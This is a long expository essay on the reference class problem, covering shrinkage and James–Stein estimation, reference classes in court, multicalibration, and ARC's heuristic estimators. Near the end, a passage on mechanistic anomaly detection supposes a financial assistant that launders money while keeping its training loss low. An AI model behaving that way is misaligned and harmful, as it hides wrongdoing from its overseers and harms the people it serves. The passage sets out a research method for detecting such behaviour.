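Kyburg's figure of 0.9 for the black ball is a long-run success rate over all draws, white and black together. Anyone who always guesses that the ball came from the urn where its colour is more common will be right 90 per cent of the time, whichever urns the balls come from. Having seen a black ball, we want the success rate for black balls alone, which can differ from 0.9. If every ball comes from the mostly white urn, for example, the guess is right after every white ball and wrong after every black one.

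Levi therefore seems right about the urns and Kyburg about the bicycle. The colour of the ball bears directly on which urn it came from, and as long as the urn stays the same, the frequency of winners among black draws is either zero or one, never 0.9. We have no comparable reason to think that Swedes with red bicycles differ in religion from other Swedes. Kyburg's rules treat the two cases alike because the narrow class has the interval [0, 1] in both, and we cannot tell from that interval whether the property defining the class is likely to matter.

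## Shrinkage and hierarchical models as weighted averages of classes

Under Kyburg's rules, a slightly larger survey of dachshunds can switch the probability that Flint has fleas from the rate for all dogs to the rate for dachshunds. Statisticians usually prefer shrinkage, which averages the two rates and gives the dachshund rate more weight as the survey grows, so the probability changes gradually.

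### How much weight the narrow class deserves

The weight usually comes from a hierarchical model, which separates variation between classes from variation within them. Suppose each breed of dog has a true average θ for some quantity. Across breeds, these averages follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ². Within a breed, individual dogs vary around θ with variance σ². If we sample *n* dogs of one breed, their average *x̄* differs from θ by a sampling error with variance σ²/*n*.

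We want to estimate θ by a weighted average of the breed's figure and the general one:

*w* *x̄* + (1 − *w*)μ.

The error in this estimate is *w*(*x̄* − θ) + (1 − *w*)(μ − θ). The first part comes from sampling, and the second from treating the breed as typical when it may not be. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is

*w*²σ²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²τ².

A larger *w* increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

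*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*) = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = σ²/τ².

The wide class counts as much as *k* observations from the narrow class. When *n* is much larger than *k*, *w* is close to 1 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the narrow class. If breeds do not really differ, τ² is zero, so *w* is zero and the estimate depends entirely on the wide class, however many dachshunds the vet has examined.

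At the best weight, the expected squared error is *w*σ²/*n*, which equals (1 − *w*)τ². This is lower than the error of the breed's own average, σ²/*n*, and that of the general average, τ². *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves the first comparison for machine-learning programs tested on many data sets. When *n* equals *k*, a vet who must choose one of the two averages would do equally well with either, and the weighted average has half their error. Reichenbach's rule allows only *w* = 0 or *w* = 1, so its error is higher whenever the best weight lies between them.

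In the flea example, the formula is equivalent to adding imaginary dogs to the sample. Suppose five per cent of dogs have fleas, and the spread between breeds gives the wide class the same weight as 100 observations. The vet then adds 100 imaginary dogs, five of them with fleas, to the survey of dachshunds. If two of 10 dachshunds had fleas, the estimate is (5 + 2)/(100 + 10), or about 6.4 per cent. If 200 of 1,000 had fleas, the estimate is 205/1,100, or about 18.6 per cent.

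| Dachshunds with fleas | Their own rate | Weight on that rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 0.09 | 6.4% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 0.91 | 18.6% |
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.33 | 4.0% |
| 10 of 500 | 2% | 0.83 | 2.5% |

Kyburg's rules used only the survey of 500, not the survey of 50 dachshunds, whereas shrinkage always uses both classes to some degree.

The second row also shows how the method can go wrong. Setting *k* to 100 assumes that flea rates across breeds have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 percentage points. A breed with a true rate of 20 per cent would be almost seven standard deviations above the average. A vet who found fleas on 200 of 1,000 dachshunds should suspect that breeds differ more than the model assumes and reduce *k*.

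### The James–Stein result

A vet with data on many breeds can estimate τ², the variance of the true breed averages. Sampling error raises the variance of the observed averages to τ² + σ²/*n*, so subtracting the known sampling variance, σ²/*n*, from the observed variance leaves an estimate of τ². Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it estimates from the data a quantity that a Bayesian would normally have to assume in advance.

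The statistician Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that shrinkage can reduce error even if the true averages do not follow a bell curve, or any other common pattern. Suppose we measure *m* unrelated quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. For each quantity we have a measurement *Xᵢ* and a guess μᵢ made beforehand. In 1961 Willard James and Stein proposed the estimate

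μᵢ + (1 − (*m* − 2)/*S*)(*Xᵢ* − μᵢ), where *S* = Σ(*Xᵢ* − μᵢ)².

If we use the measurements themselves as estimates, the expected total squared error is *m*. With three or more quantities, the James–Stein estimate has a lower expected total, whatever the true values are. If every guess is exactly right, the expected total is 2. Bad guesses do little harm because they make *S* large, which keeps the estimates close to the measurements. In the hierarchical model, the fraction (*m* − 2)/*S* is an estimate of 1 − *w*, the weight on the wide class. A common variant shrinks the measurements towards their own mean, which requires at least four quantities and replaces *m* − 2 with *m* − 3.

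Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, explain the result with a graph of true values against measurements. The line that best predicts the true values is usually flatter than the line on which each true value equals its measurement. This is because an extreme measurement is probably extreme partly because of error, so the best prediction is less extreme. We can't draw the flatter line directly without knowing the true values, but shrinkage approximates it from the spread of the measurements.

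### Eighteen batters and thirty-six cities

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method on baseball batting averages, the share of a player's official times at bat that produce a hit. They used the records of 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The formula gave a weight of 0.209 to the player's own average and 0.791 to the mean of all 18.

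Efron and Morris measured errors on a scale that gives every player's early record a sampling variance of about 1. The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own records and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, 3.5 times smaller. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. In ordinary batting averages, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) fell from about 0.065 to about 0.035.

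Most of this gain came from using the wide class. Predicting the group's early average of 0.265 for everyone would have given a typical error of about 0.037, nearly as small as shrinkage's. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying only on a player's own 45 observations, but weak evidence that the formula's exact weight matters.

Shrinkage can reduce total error while making the estimates for some players worse. Roberto Clemente began with an average of 0.400, the best of the 18. Shrinkage reduced this to 0.290, but he hit 0.346 for the rest of the season, slightly closer to the original figure. Efron and Morris had deliberately included an exceptional hitter to make the test harder. They also tried limiting how far shrinkage could move any one estimate. Without a limit, the expected squared error for a player could be as much as 4.6 times that from using the player's own record.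 One version of the limit lowered this maximum to about 1.5 times and kept 80 per cent of the expected reduction in total error. With this limit, Clemente's estimate was 0.351, but the total error for all 18 players was somewhat higher than with full shrinkage.

*Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (2023) uses the phrase "tyranny of the majority" for this problem, in which a method that minimises total error may be inaccurate for unusual individuals. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives a condition for when this happens. Replacing a class's own figure with the general one helps that class only if the squared distance between its true value and the general figure is smaller than its sampling variance. For a weighted average that gives the class's own figure weight *w*, that limit is multiplied by (1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*). With ten dachshunds and *k* = 100, shrinkage improves the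 expected accuracy for dachshunds if their true flea rate is between about 1.2 and 18 per cent. Nearly all breeds would fall within that range if the assumed spread is right. If the true rate for dachshunds is 20 per cent, the vet's estimate would be more accurate on average using the ten dogs alone.

The baseball players had all batted the same number of times, so they all received the same weight. Efron and Morris also studied toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, where the sample sizes differed. The city with the highest observed rate was 29 per cent above the level expected from its residents' ages, but this figure had a large sampling error. Shrinkage reduced it to 3.5 per cent, which moved the city from first place to twelfth. The next city was 21 per cent above its expected level with a much smaller sampling error, and its estimate fell only to 19 per cent.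 A health service that sent help to the cities with the highest raw rates might have started with one whose high rate was mostly due to sampling error.

### Which classes to pool

The main objection is that somebody still has to choose which classes to pool. A vet could shrink the dachshund figure towards the average for all breeds or towards the average for hunting breeds. Suppose the hunting breeds have an average flea rate of 15 per cent, also worth 100 observations. If 2 of 10 dachshunds are infested, shrinking towards the hunting breeds gives an estimate of about 15.5 per cent, while shrinking towards all breeds gives 6.4. If 200 of 1,000 are infested, the choice matters much less, because the estimates are 19.5 and 18.6 per cent. The reference class problem therefore remains when the narrow class has little data, which is when shrinkage has the most effect.

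The James–Stein result holds even for absurd combinations of classes, so it cannot be used to decide which classes to pool. Vassend and colleagues discuss an example from Efron and Morris that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40 per cent of a sample of cars are foreign, shrinkage lowers that figure towards the mean of all 19 numbers, about 27 per cent. If we record the 60 per cent of domestic cars instead, shrinkage lowers that figure too. The two estimates then add up to less than 100 per cent, so they cannot both be right. Either choice reduces the expected total error over all 19 quantities, but someone interested only in Chicago has no reason to care about that total.

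The reduction in total error is also tiny when the quantities have little in common. If 18 true values each lie ten standard errors from the guesses, the James–Stein formula guarantees a reduction of less than one per cent. Vassend and colleagues report that some statisticians would not use shrinkage without prior information that picks out a sensible target. That seems too strict if the aim is total accuracy, but reasonable if the aim is a good estimate for one class.

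Even classes that look related may not be worth pooling. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that shrinking forecasts towards the mean for a cluster of questions did not meaningfully improve the Brier score, a mean squared error for probability forecasts. Neither did versions that allowed for unequal variances or used log-odds. Questions on the same subject can have very different answers, so a shared subject may be a poor reason to pull their probabilities together. Shrinkage can even do harm, as it did to one estimate of a neural network's activations. The choice of group also affects which method to use. In a later baseball study, *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, a new empirical Bayes method did particularly well on the full set of players but less well on more homogeneous subsets.

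One reply to the objection uses exchangeability. A set of classes is exchangeable for a person if swapping the classes' labels would not change that person's probabilities. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the example of several hospitals whose names give no information about their success rates. Patients within one hospital are exchangeable with each other, but not with patients elsewhere, because hospitals may differ. The hospitals' success rates are also exchangeable. This justifies treating the rates as draws from a common distribution, which lets us learn about one hospital from the others. If we know something relevant about each hospital, we should use it in the model to predict the success rate.

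On this view, the vet should pool dachshunds with all other breeds only if nothing known beforehand suggests that dachshunds are unusual. If hunting breeds tend to have more fleas, the vet should shrink the dachshund estimate towards the figure for hunting breeds. Clemente's earlier seasons were also a reason not to treat him as exchangeable with the other 17 players. For Petersen, the Swede with a red bicycle, *n* is zero, so if such Swedes are exchangeable with other groups of Swedes, the estimate stays at the general figure of 0.9.

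Exchangeability can be a demanding assumption in medical trials. A trial may estimate a treatment's effect separately for men and women and for several regions. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes pooling across regions alone from pooling across regions and sexes together. Pooling across regions alone assumes only that we can't say beforehand which region will respond unusually. Pooling across both treats a difference between regions and a difference between sexes as exchangeable, which is a much stronger assumption. Pooling across one variable also has a weakness, because two to five regions give little information about how much regions vary.

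Exchangeability therefore still requires judgement, but it makes that judgement easier to criticise, because anyone who objects to pooling a set of classes can say which one they expect to differ and why.

### Settling reference classes in court

Another reply comes from model selection, the branch of statistics that deals with how complicated a model should be. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) proposes using it in court, where each side has an incentive to choose a convenient class. In one example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. A low background risk helps her case, so she might compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant might emphasise that she smokes or takes hormone supplements.

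The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued in 2007 that such choices are ultimately a matter of judgement. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) accepts this but denies that it rules out formal analysis. Cheng goes further and argues that choosing a class and choosing a model are the same problem. A class that is too narrow is like a model that fits random noise, and one that is too broad is like a model that misses a real pattern. Statisticians have criteria for balancing these two faults. Nobody knows how to find the best model, but Cheng points out that a court only has to decide which side's class is better.

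As Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, explains, Cheng suggests criteria such as Akaike's. In its usual form, Akaike's criterion gives each model the score

2*p* − 2 ln *L*,

where *p* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model and *L* is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. The lowest score wins. For fleas, one model gives all dogs the same rate and another gives dachshunds a rate of their own. The second has one more adjustable quantity, so it wins only if it increases 2 ln *L* by more than 2. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dogs have fleas, including one of 50 dachshunds. Separate rates increase 2 ln *L* by about 1.3, so the criterion favours the wider class. With ten times as many dogs in every group, the increase is about 13 and the criterion favours separate rates.

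This is a clear and repeatable way to decide, but it still selects one class and discards the other. Shrinkage would give dachshunds a rate between those of the two classes, which a court could use if it needs a number rather than a choice between classes. The criterion also favors models that fit well across all the data, while a court is concerned with one person.

Other critics question how much the criteria can help. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, calls Cheng's approach workable but prefers to ask which features are correlated with the outcome. The ideal class then contains the cases that share all the relevant features, although it may be too small to use. Franklin also doubts that simplicity is valuable in itself, because some smooth curves with many adjustable parameters predict well. *The Material Theory of Induction* makes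 the related argument that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the subject.

Buchholz adds that the criteria work badly when many features are relevant and there are few cases. A model with all the features will fit noise, while a simpler one must leave out features that matter. He argues that deep neural networks can sometimes avoid this problem, because they can use very many features and still predict new cases well. This applies only with plenty of data, which courts rarely have about the people before them.

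Overfitting is a further problem if lawyers look at the data before proposing their classes. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that selection criteria cannot correct overfitting when people design models after seeing the data or consider too many models without good reason. A lawyer who tries a hundred classes and presents the most favourable one does both. The penalty in Akaike's criterion depends on the number of adjustable parameters in the winning model, but not on the 99 classes the lawyer rejected. Cheng's proposal would therefore work best if both sides had to name their classes before seeing the results.

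The drug-smuggling case *United States v. Shonubi* raises a more basic objection. Customs officers caught Charles Shonubi at New York's Kennedy Airport with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence showed he had made seven earlier trips. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The trial court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, but a higher court rejected that figure for lack of "specific evidence". The higher court also rejected a later estimate for the earlier trips, based on an analysis of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport.

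Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, argues that whether to judge people by such statistics is a question of legal values, including personal autonomy. In an example he takes from L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. If a probability above one half were enough to win a civil case, the organisers could win against each of the 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. A better reference class would not help, because the 0.501 probability that a given spectator did not pay is correct. Model selection can improve an estimate, but a court must first decide whether an estimate of that kind is enough.

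Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, give a more statistical explanation for the reluctance to convict on a single figure. A probability from one model is a best case, since it assumes the model and its reference class are right. In one real case, a woman blamed a bus company for an accident because it was the only company officially operating on the street. A probability based on this might have been misleading if other companies' buses used the street at the time. Cheng's method addresses part of this doubt by comparing the classes each side proposes, but both could be poor.

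*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because we can choose a prediction method according to the groups for which we want correct averages. For example, a vet who treats mostly dachshunds would want predictions that are right on average for dachshunds, while a shelter would want the same for all its dogs. The choice then depends on the purpose of the estimate, which neither exchangeability nor Akaike's criterion takes into account. This argument leaves open what to do when the same prediction has to serve several overlapping groups, which a method called multicalibration addresses.

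## Predictions that are right on average in many overlapping groups

A hospital that predicts which patients will need to come back uses the same predictions for older patients, for diabetics and for older diabetics. Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that making many predictions at once changes the reference class problem. They accept that data cannot solve what they call the individual problem, which concerns one prediction about one person. The problem at scale concerns models that turn people's records into probabilities, and it arises when two models fit the data equally well but often give the same people very different probabilities. They claim that anyone with enough data can solve this second problem.

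Roth and Tolbert illustrate the individual problem with Renée Bolinger's variant of the rodeo case. Of 1,000 spectators, 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are former Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three are Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 if he is classed as a spectator, 0.1 if he is classed as a former scout, and 0.33 if he is classed as a Canadian. They see no basis for choosing between the last two.

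Together, though, the figures show that Alfred paid, which none of the three classes shows by itself. If he had not paid, the nine scouts and two Canadians who did would be 11 different people, but only 10 people paid. If 20 spectators had paid instead, any probability from 0 to 1 that Alfred paid would fit the figures. Matching several group averages at once can therefore narrow the prediction for an individual more than matching any single average does, but it may also not narrow it at all.

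### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A predictor is multiaccurate for a list of groups if its average prediction in each group is close to the actual frequency there. The groups may overlap. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, write the condition as

|E[*c*(*x*)(*y* − *p*(*x*))]| ≤ τ for every *c* in the list.

Here *x* is a person's record, *p*(*x*) is the prediction, and *y* is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. E means the average over the whole population, and τ is the tolerance. For a group, *c*(*x*) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so only members' errors count. Small groups get less protection, because a tolerance of 0.01 over the whole population allows an average error of 0.5 in a group that makes up two per cent of it. The functions *c* can also be models. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*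 (2026) describes multiaccuracy more generally as a guarantee that no model in a comparison set correlates with the predictor's errors.

Multiaccuracy allows errors to cancel within a group. Suppose 40 per cent of patients over 65 return to hospital, and a model assigns 0.2 to a random half of them and 0.6 to the rest. The average prediction, 0.4, is correct, but only 40 per cent of the patients with a prediction of 0.6 return. If the predictor were calibrated, about 60 per cent of the people given 0.6 would have the outcome. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on the list. Roth and Tolbert define multicalibration as being right on average in every listed class, where a class can depend on the predictions, such as "patients over 65 with a prediction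 of 0.6".

Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) explains that fitting a linear or logistic regression to people's group memberships is enough. But multiaccurate predictions can be uninformative. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that in some cases a rule in the comparison set has a correlation of one half with the outcomes, yet no way of processing a multiaccurate predictor's output gives any correlation. If the predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, which is only slightly harder to achieve, rounding its predictions to yes or no does at least as well as the best rule in the set.

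### Correcting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave an algorithm for reaching multicalibration from any starting predictor. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Find a listed group whose average prediction differs from the actual frequency by more than the tolerance.
2. Add the difference, Δ, to the prediction for every member of that group.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

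Correcting one group can spoil the predictions for another that overlaps with it, so it is not obvious that the process ever stops. The proof that it does uses squared error. If a member has prediction *f* and outcome *y*, the correction reduces the squared error by

(*f* − *y*)² − (*f* + Δ − *y*)² = 2Δ(*y* − *f*) − Δ².

The average of *y* − *f* over the group is Δ, so the average reduction is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². If the group makes up a share μ of the population, the population's average squared error falls by μΔ². That error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so if every listed group has a share of at least *m* and the tolerance is ε, the algorithm makes fewer than 1/(*m*ε²) corrections.

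Suppose a hospital has 400 patients, 200 of them over 65 and 200 diabetic, with 100 in both groups. Its model starts by predicting 0.2 for everyone. In fact 40 per cent of each group return, mostly because older diabetics do so often. (The figures are invented.)

| Patients (100 in each row) | Actual rate | Start | After correcting over-65s | After correcting diabetics | If corrections continue |
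|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 and diabetic | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Over 65 only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Diabetic only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Squared error, all patients | | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.193 |

The average prediction for patients over 65 is too low by 0.2, so the algorithm raises each of their predictions by that amount. This also raises the average for diabetics from 0.2 to 0.3, which is still 0.1 too low, so the algorithm adds 0.1 to every diabetic's prediction. That raises the average for patients over 65 to 0.45, which is 0.05 too high. Each correction is half the size of the one before, and with a tolerance of 0.03 the algorithm stops after three corrections in total.

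Both averages are then nearly right, but the predictions for older diabetics are still much too low. The predictions for patients with only one of the two characteristics were correct at the start and are now worse, much as shrinkage made Clemente's estimate worse. If the hospital adds "over 65 and diabetic" to the list, further corrections make the predictions in all four rows match the actual rates.

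### When two predictors disagree

Roth and Tolbert reject Buchholz's claim about deep neural networks because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same people. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to use such disagreements to improve the predictions.

Suppose one model predicts 0.5 and another predicts 0.3 for the same 100 of the 400 patients. At least one model's average prediction for those patients must be off by 0.1 or more, whatever share of them return. If 35 return, the model that predicted 0.5 is too high by 0.15. Lowering its predictions for these patients by 0.15 reduces its mean squared error over all 400 by 0.25 × 0.15², or about 0.006, and leaves the two models 0.05 apart.

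The general procedure, called Reconcile, collects everyone for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than ε. It then splits them by which model's prediction is higher, because disagreements in opposite directions could cancel. If the models disagree about a share α of the population, at least one of these two groups contains a share of α/2 or more. In that group, at least one model is wrong by ε/2 or more on average, so a correction can reduce its squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. The procedure repeats until the models disagree about less than a share α of the population. With exact frequencies, neither model's error ever rises. In practice, the procedure estimates the frequencies from outcome data that neither model was trained on.

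Roth and Tolbert give an example in which two models each start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and their predictions must end up within 0.05 of each other for 95 per cent of people. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. The requirement does not grow with the amount of information in each person's record.

The procedure can be much faster than that. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting income. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly all cases it removed the models' disagreement completely. When the researchers reconciled larger sets of models one after another, the result was more accurate on average than a majority vote or a randomly chosen model, but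 averaging the models did better on a regression task about crime.

If disagreement between two models shows how to improve one of them, it is puzzling that researchers keep finding equally accurate models that disagree. Roth and colleagues answer that training usually searches within one type of model, such as decision trees of limited depth, and a corrected model may not be of that type.

### Missing data, missing groups and single people

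All these methods need outcome data for the groups they correct. To estimate the return rate of older diabetics to within 0.03 with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital would need records of about 1,000 of them. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding more groups takes little extra data. But it also grows as the smallest group becomes rarer, so adding smaller groups takes much more. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient define more than a million combinations, and most will contain too few patients to check. Reichenbach's condition that the statistics be reliable therefore still applies, even though nobody has to choose a single class.

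Somebody must also supply the list of groups. In the hospital example, the list left out the group of all patients, and if the corrections continue, the predictions imply about 133 returns when only 120 patients came back. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that no list can cover every group, since that would require essentially perfect predictions. They propose listing every large enough group that a certain kind of computation can identify, such as every combination of four recorded attributes. Roth and colleagues propose letting critics add groups later. Anyone can challenge a model by naming a large group for which its average prediction is wrong, or by proposing a rival model, and the challenge leads to a correction.

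This works well when critics notice the problem, but agreement between models is not evidence that they have noticed it. Two models that both predict 0.2 for all 400 patients agree completely, so Reconcile would leave them unchanged. The result also depends on which models people compare and in what order. On one set of income data, Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, study how a model's predictions for individuals could change if chance had produced different outcomes in its training data. Reconciling two models on the same data does not remove this source of arbitrariness.

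Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement but not truth. They compare a world where every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from rainfall records alone, even though each day's probability of rain is one half in the first and either zero or one in the second. But if another forecaster reliably made better predictions, anyone who believed in the 50 per cent chance would have to abandon that belief.

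They also consider Kasey, who belongs to the one per cent of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They admit they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. Because such people are rare, an institution can refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to them. This is sensible advice for a parole board, but it does not help people for whom both models agree on the wrong number.

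The main philosophical objection is that correct group averages do not determine what a prediction means for one person. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, imagines Emily, a white 20-year-old woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80 per cent of white people and 80 per cent of 20-year-olds, but in only 67.5 per cent of women and 70 per cent of white 20-year-old women. The scores are calibrated by race and age but not by sex, so calibration does not settle which figure applies to Emily. Hu acknowledges that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but argues that it gives scores a consistent meaning only to the extent that it solves the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor we can define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong.

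If the data include enough white 20-year-old women, adding that group to the list would partly solve Emily's problem. Her prediction would change to 0.7, which the accuracy argument for narrow classes also favours. Hu is right that the same question then arises about her health, her job and everything else the list omits. Roth and Tolbert do not deny this, since they leave the individual problem unsolved, as we would expect from Hájek's argument.

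How much this matters depends on who is using the predictions. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* proves that if predictions give the right totals for every set of cases with equal stakes, the policy with the higher expected benefit also produces the higher total benefit. A hospital that allocates thousands of home visits can rely on averages in this way. Averages probably offer little assurance for a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, according to the same paper, because we can't assume that predictions are well calibrated over such a small set.

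## How a heuristic estimator should respond to a more detailed argument

Multicalibration improves predictions by comparing them with outcomes in large groups. This doesn't work for the average output of one particular neural network, because that is a single fixed number. ARC hopes to estimate such numbers with a hypothetical algorithm called G, which takes a mathematical expression and a set of heuristic arguments about it, and returns an estimate. Nobody has found a satisfactory G, so researchers have studied what properties it should have, including how its estimate should change when it receives more arguments.

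### A proof checker that always gives an estimate

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares the heuristic estimator G to a proof checker, a program that decides whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. Neither program looks for arguments itself. But a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof, while G always returns a number, even with no arguments. A single proof settles a question, but heuristic arguments are defeasible, so G must be able to take several into account.

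Christiano and colleagues (2022) list properties that G should have. Here *X* and *Y* are expressions, and G(*Y* | Π) is the estimate of *Y* from the set of arguments Π.

- Constants: the estimate of a plain number, such as 2, is that number.
- Linearity: G(*aX* + *bY* | Π) = *a*G(*X* | Π) + *b*G(*Y* | Π) for any numbers *a* and *b*.
- Respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that *Y* is at least zero can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments G receives.
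- Indifference to irrelevant arguments: an argument with no bearing on *Y* leaves the estimate unchanged, and so does repeating or reordering arguments.
- Presumption of independence: unless an argument shows a connection between *X* and *Y*, G(*XY* | Π) = G(*X* | Π) × G(*Y* | Π).

The presumption of independence and the rule about irrelevant arguments are still informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument shows a connection or is irrelevant.

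An estimator can easily satisfy one of these properties and fail another. For example, it could respect proofs by returning the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has shown to be possible. Suppose *A* and *B* are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) are also 0 or 1, so the midpoint rule gives ½ for each, or 2 in total. But exactly one of the four products equals 1, so the total must be 1. If G treats *A* and *B* as independent, each with an average of ½, it estimates each product at ¼ and gets the correct total.

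The 2022 paper also shows how a further argument should change an estimate. Suppose one argument proves that a circuit outputs 1 only when ten intermediate values all equal 1, and that each equals 1 for half of all inputs. With no known connection between the values, G should estimate that the circuit outputs 1 for about one in 1,000 inputs. If a second argument proves that two of the ten values are almost always equal, the estimate should double to about one in 500. The second argument, which gives no figure for the circuit by itself, only removes one of the independence assumptions behind the earlier estimate, much as Simon's remark about Herbert removed a reason for believing Herbert's report.

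### Explaining what a network does

A heuristic explanation of a network's behaviour is a set of arguments from which G can estimate that behaviour correctly. Suppose a trained network has a low average loss, where loss measures how bad its outputs are. Without any arguments, G should treat the network as if its weights were random and estimate a high loss. Arguments that describe what the network has learned should bring the estimate down. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read, because only G has to use it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network at less than one half.

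An explanation might also show that a network produced a particular output for an unusual reason. Suppose a set of arguments explains that a financial assistant had a low average loss in training because it makes sensible investments, and the assistant then has a low loss on a new request. If G estimates a low loss for this request from the same arguments, the usual reasons account for the result. If G estimates a high loss, something else must account for it, and the output needs investigation. The assistant might, for example, have laundered money without raising its loss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this method mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it aside to work on why networks have low loss.

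### The sum of twenty digits

The 2024 paper illustrates how G should respond to more detail with a sum that anyone can check. The sum, *Y*, adds up the sixth digit after the decimal point in the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. Without any arguments, each of the twenty digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so G should estimate each at 4.5 and *Y* at 90.

Now suppose someone proves that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. G should replace one 4.5 with 5 and leave the other nineteen alone, which gives 90.5. Each further proof replaces another 4.5 until the estimate is exact:

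| Digits that G has proofs for | Their sum | 4.5 for each other digit | Estimate of *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| √101 to √110 | 37 | 45 | 82 |
| All twenty | 78 | 0 | 78 |

Here, one set of arguments is more detailed than another when it contains everything in the other and at least one more argument. The estimate from the larger set replaces the estimate from the smaller one, just as the flea rate for dachshunds replaces the rate for dogs. But the bird rule and the penguin rule support opposite conclusions about Tweety, so one has to override the other. By itself, the proof about √101 gives only one digit, so it doesn't support 90.5 over 90. Most of the new estimate, 85.5 out of 90.5, still comes from the default of 4.5 for each of the other digits. G therefore revises a single calculation and does not have to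 choose between two rules.

An argument can also narrow a digit down without determining it. Suppose someone first proves that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879. Its sixth digit must then be 5, 6, 7 or 8, so G should use their average, 6.5, and estimate *Y* at 92. Given the full proof, G should use 5 instead, which lowers the estimate to 90.5. These updates are closer to narrowing a reference class, first from all ten digits to four and then to one. Unlike the flea rate in a small survey of dachshunds, a proven digit has no sampling error, so there is no reason to shrink it towards 4.5.

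### Iterated estimation

The 2024 paper adds the principle that G should not be able to predict its own errors. If G's current arguments imply that its estimate will probably rise when it receives more arguments, G should raise the estimate now.

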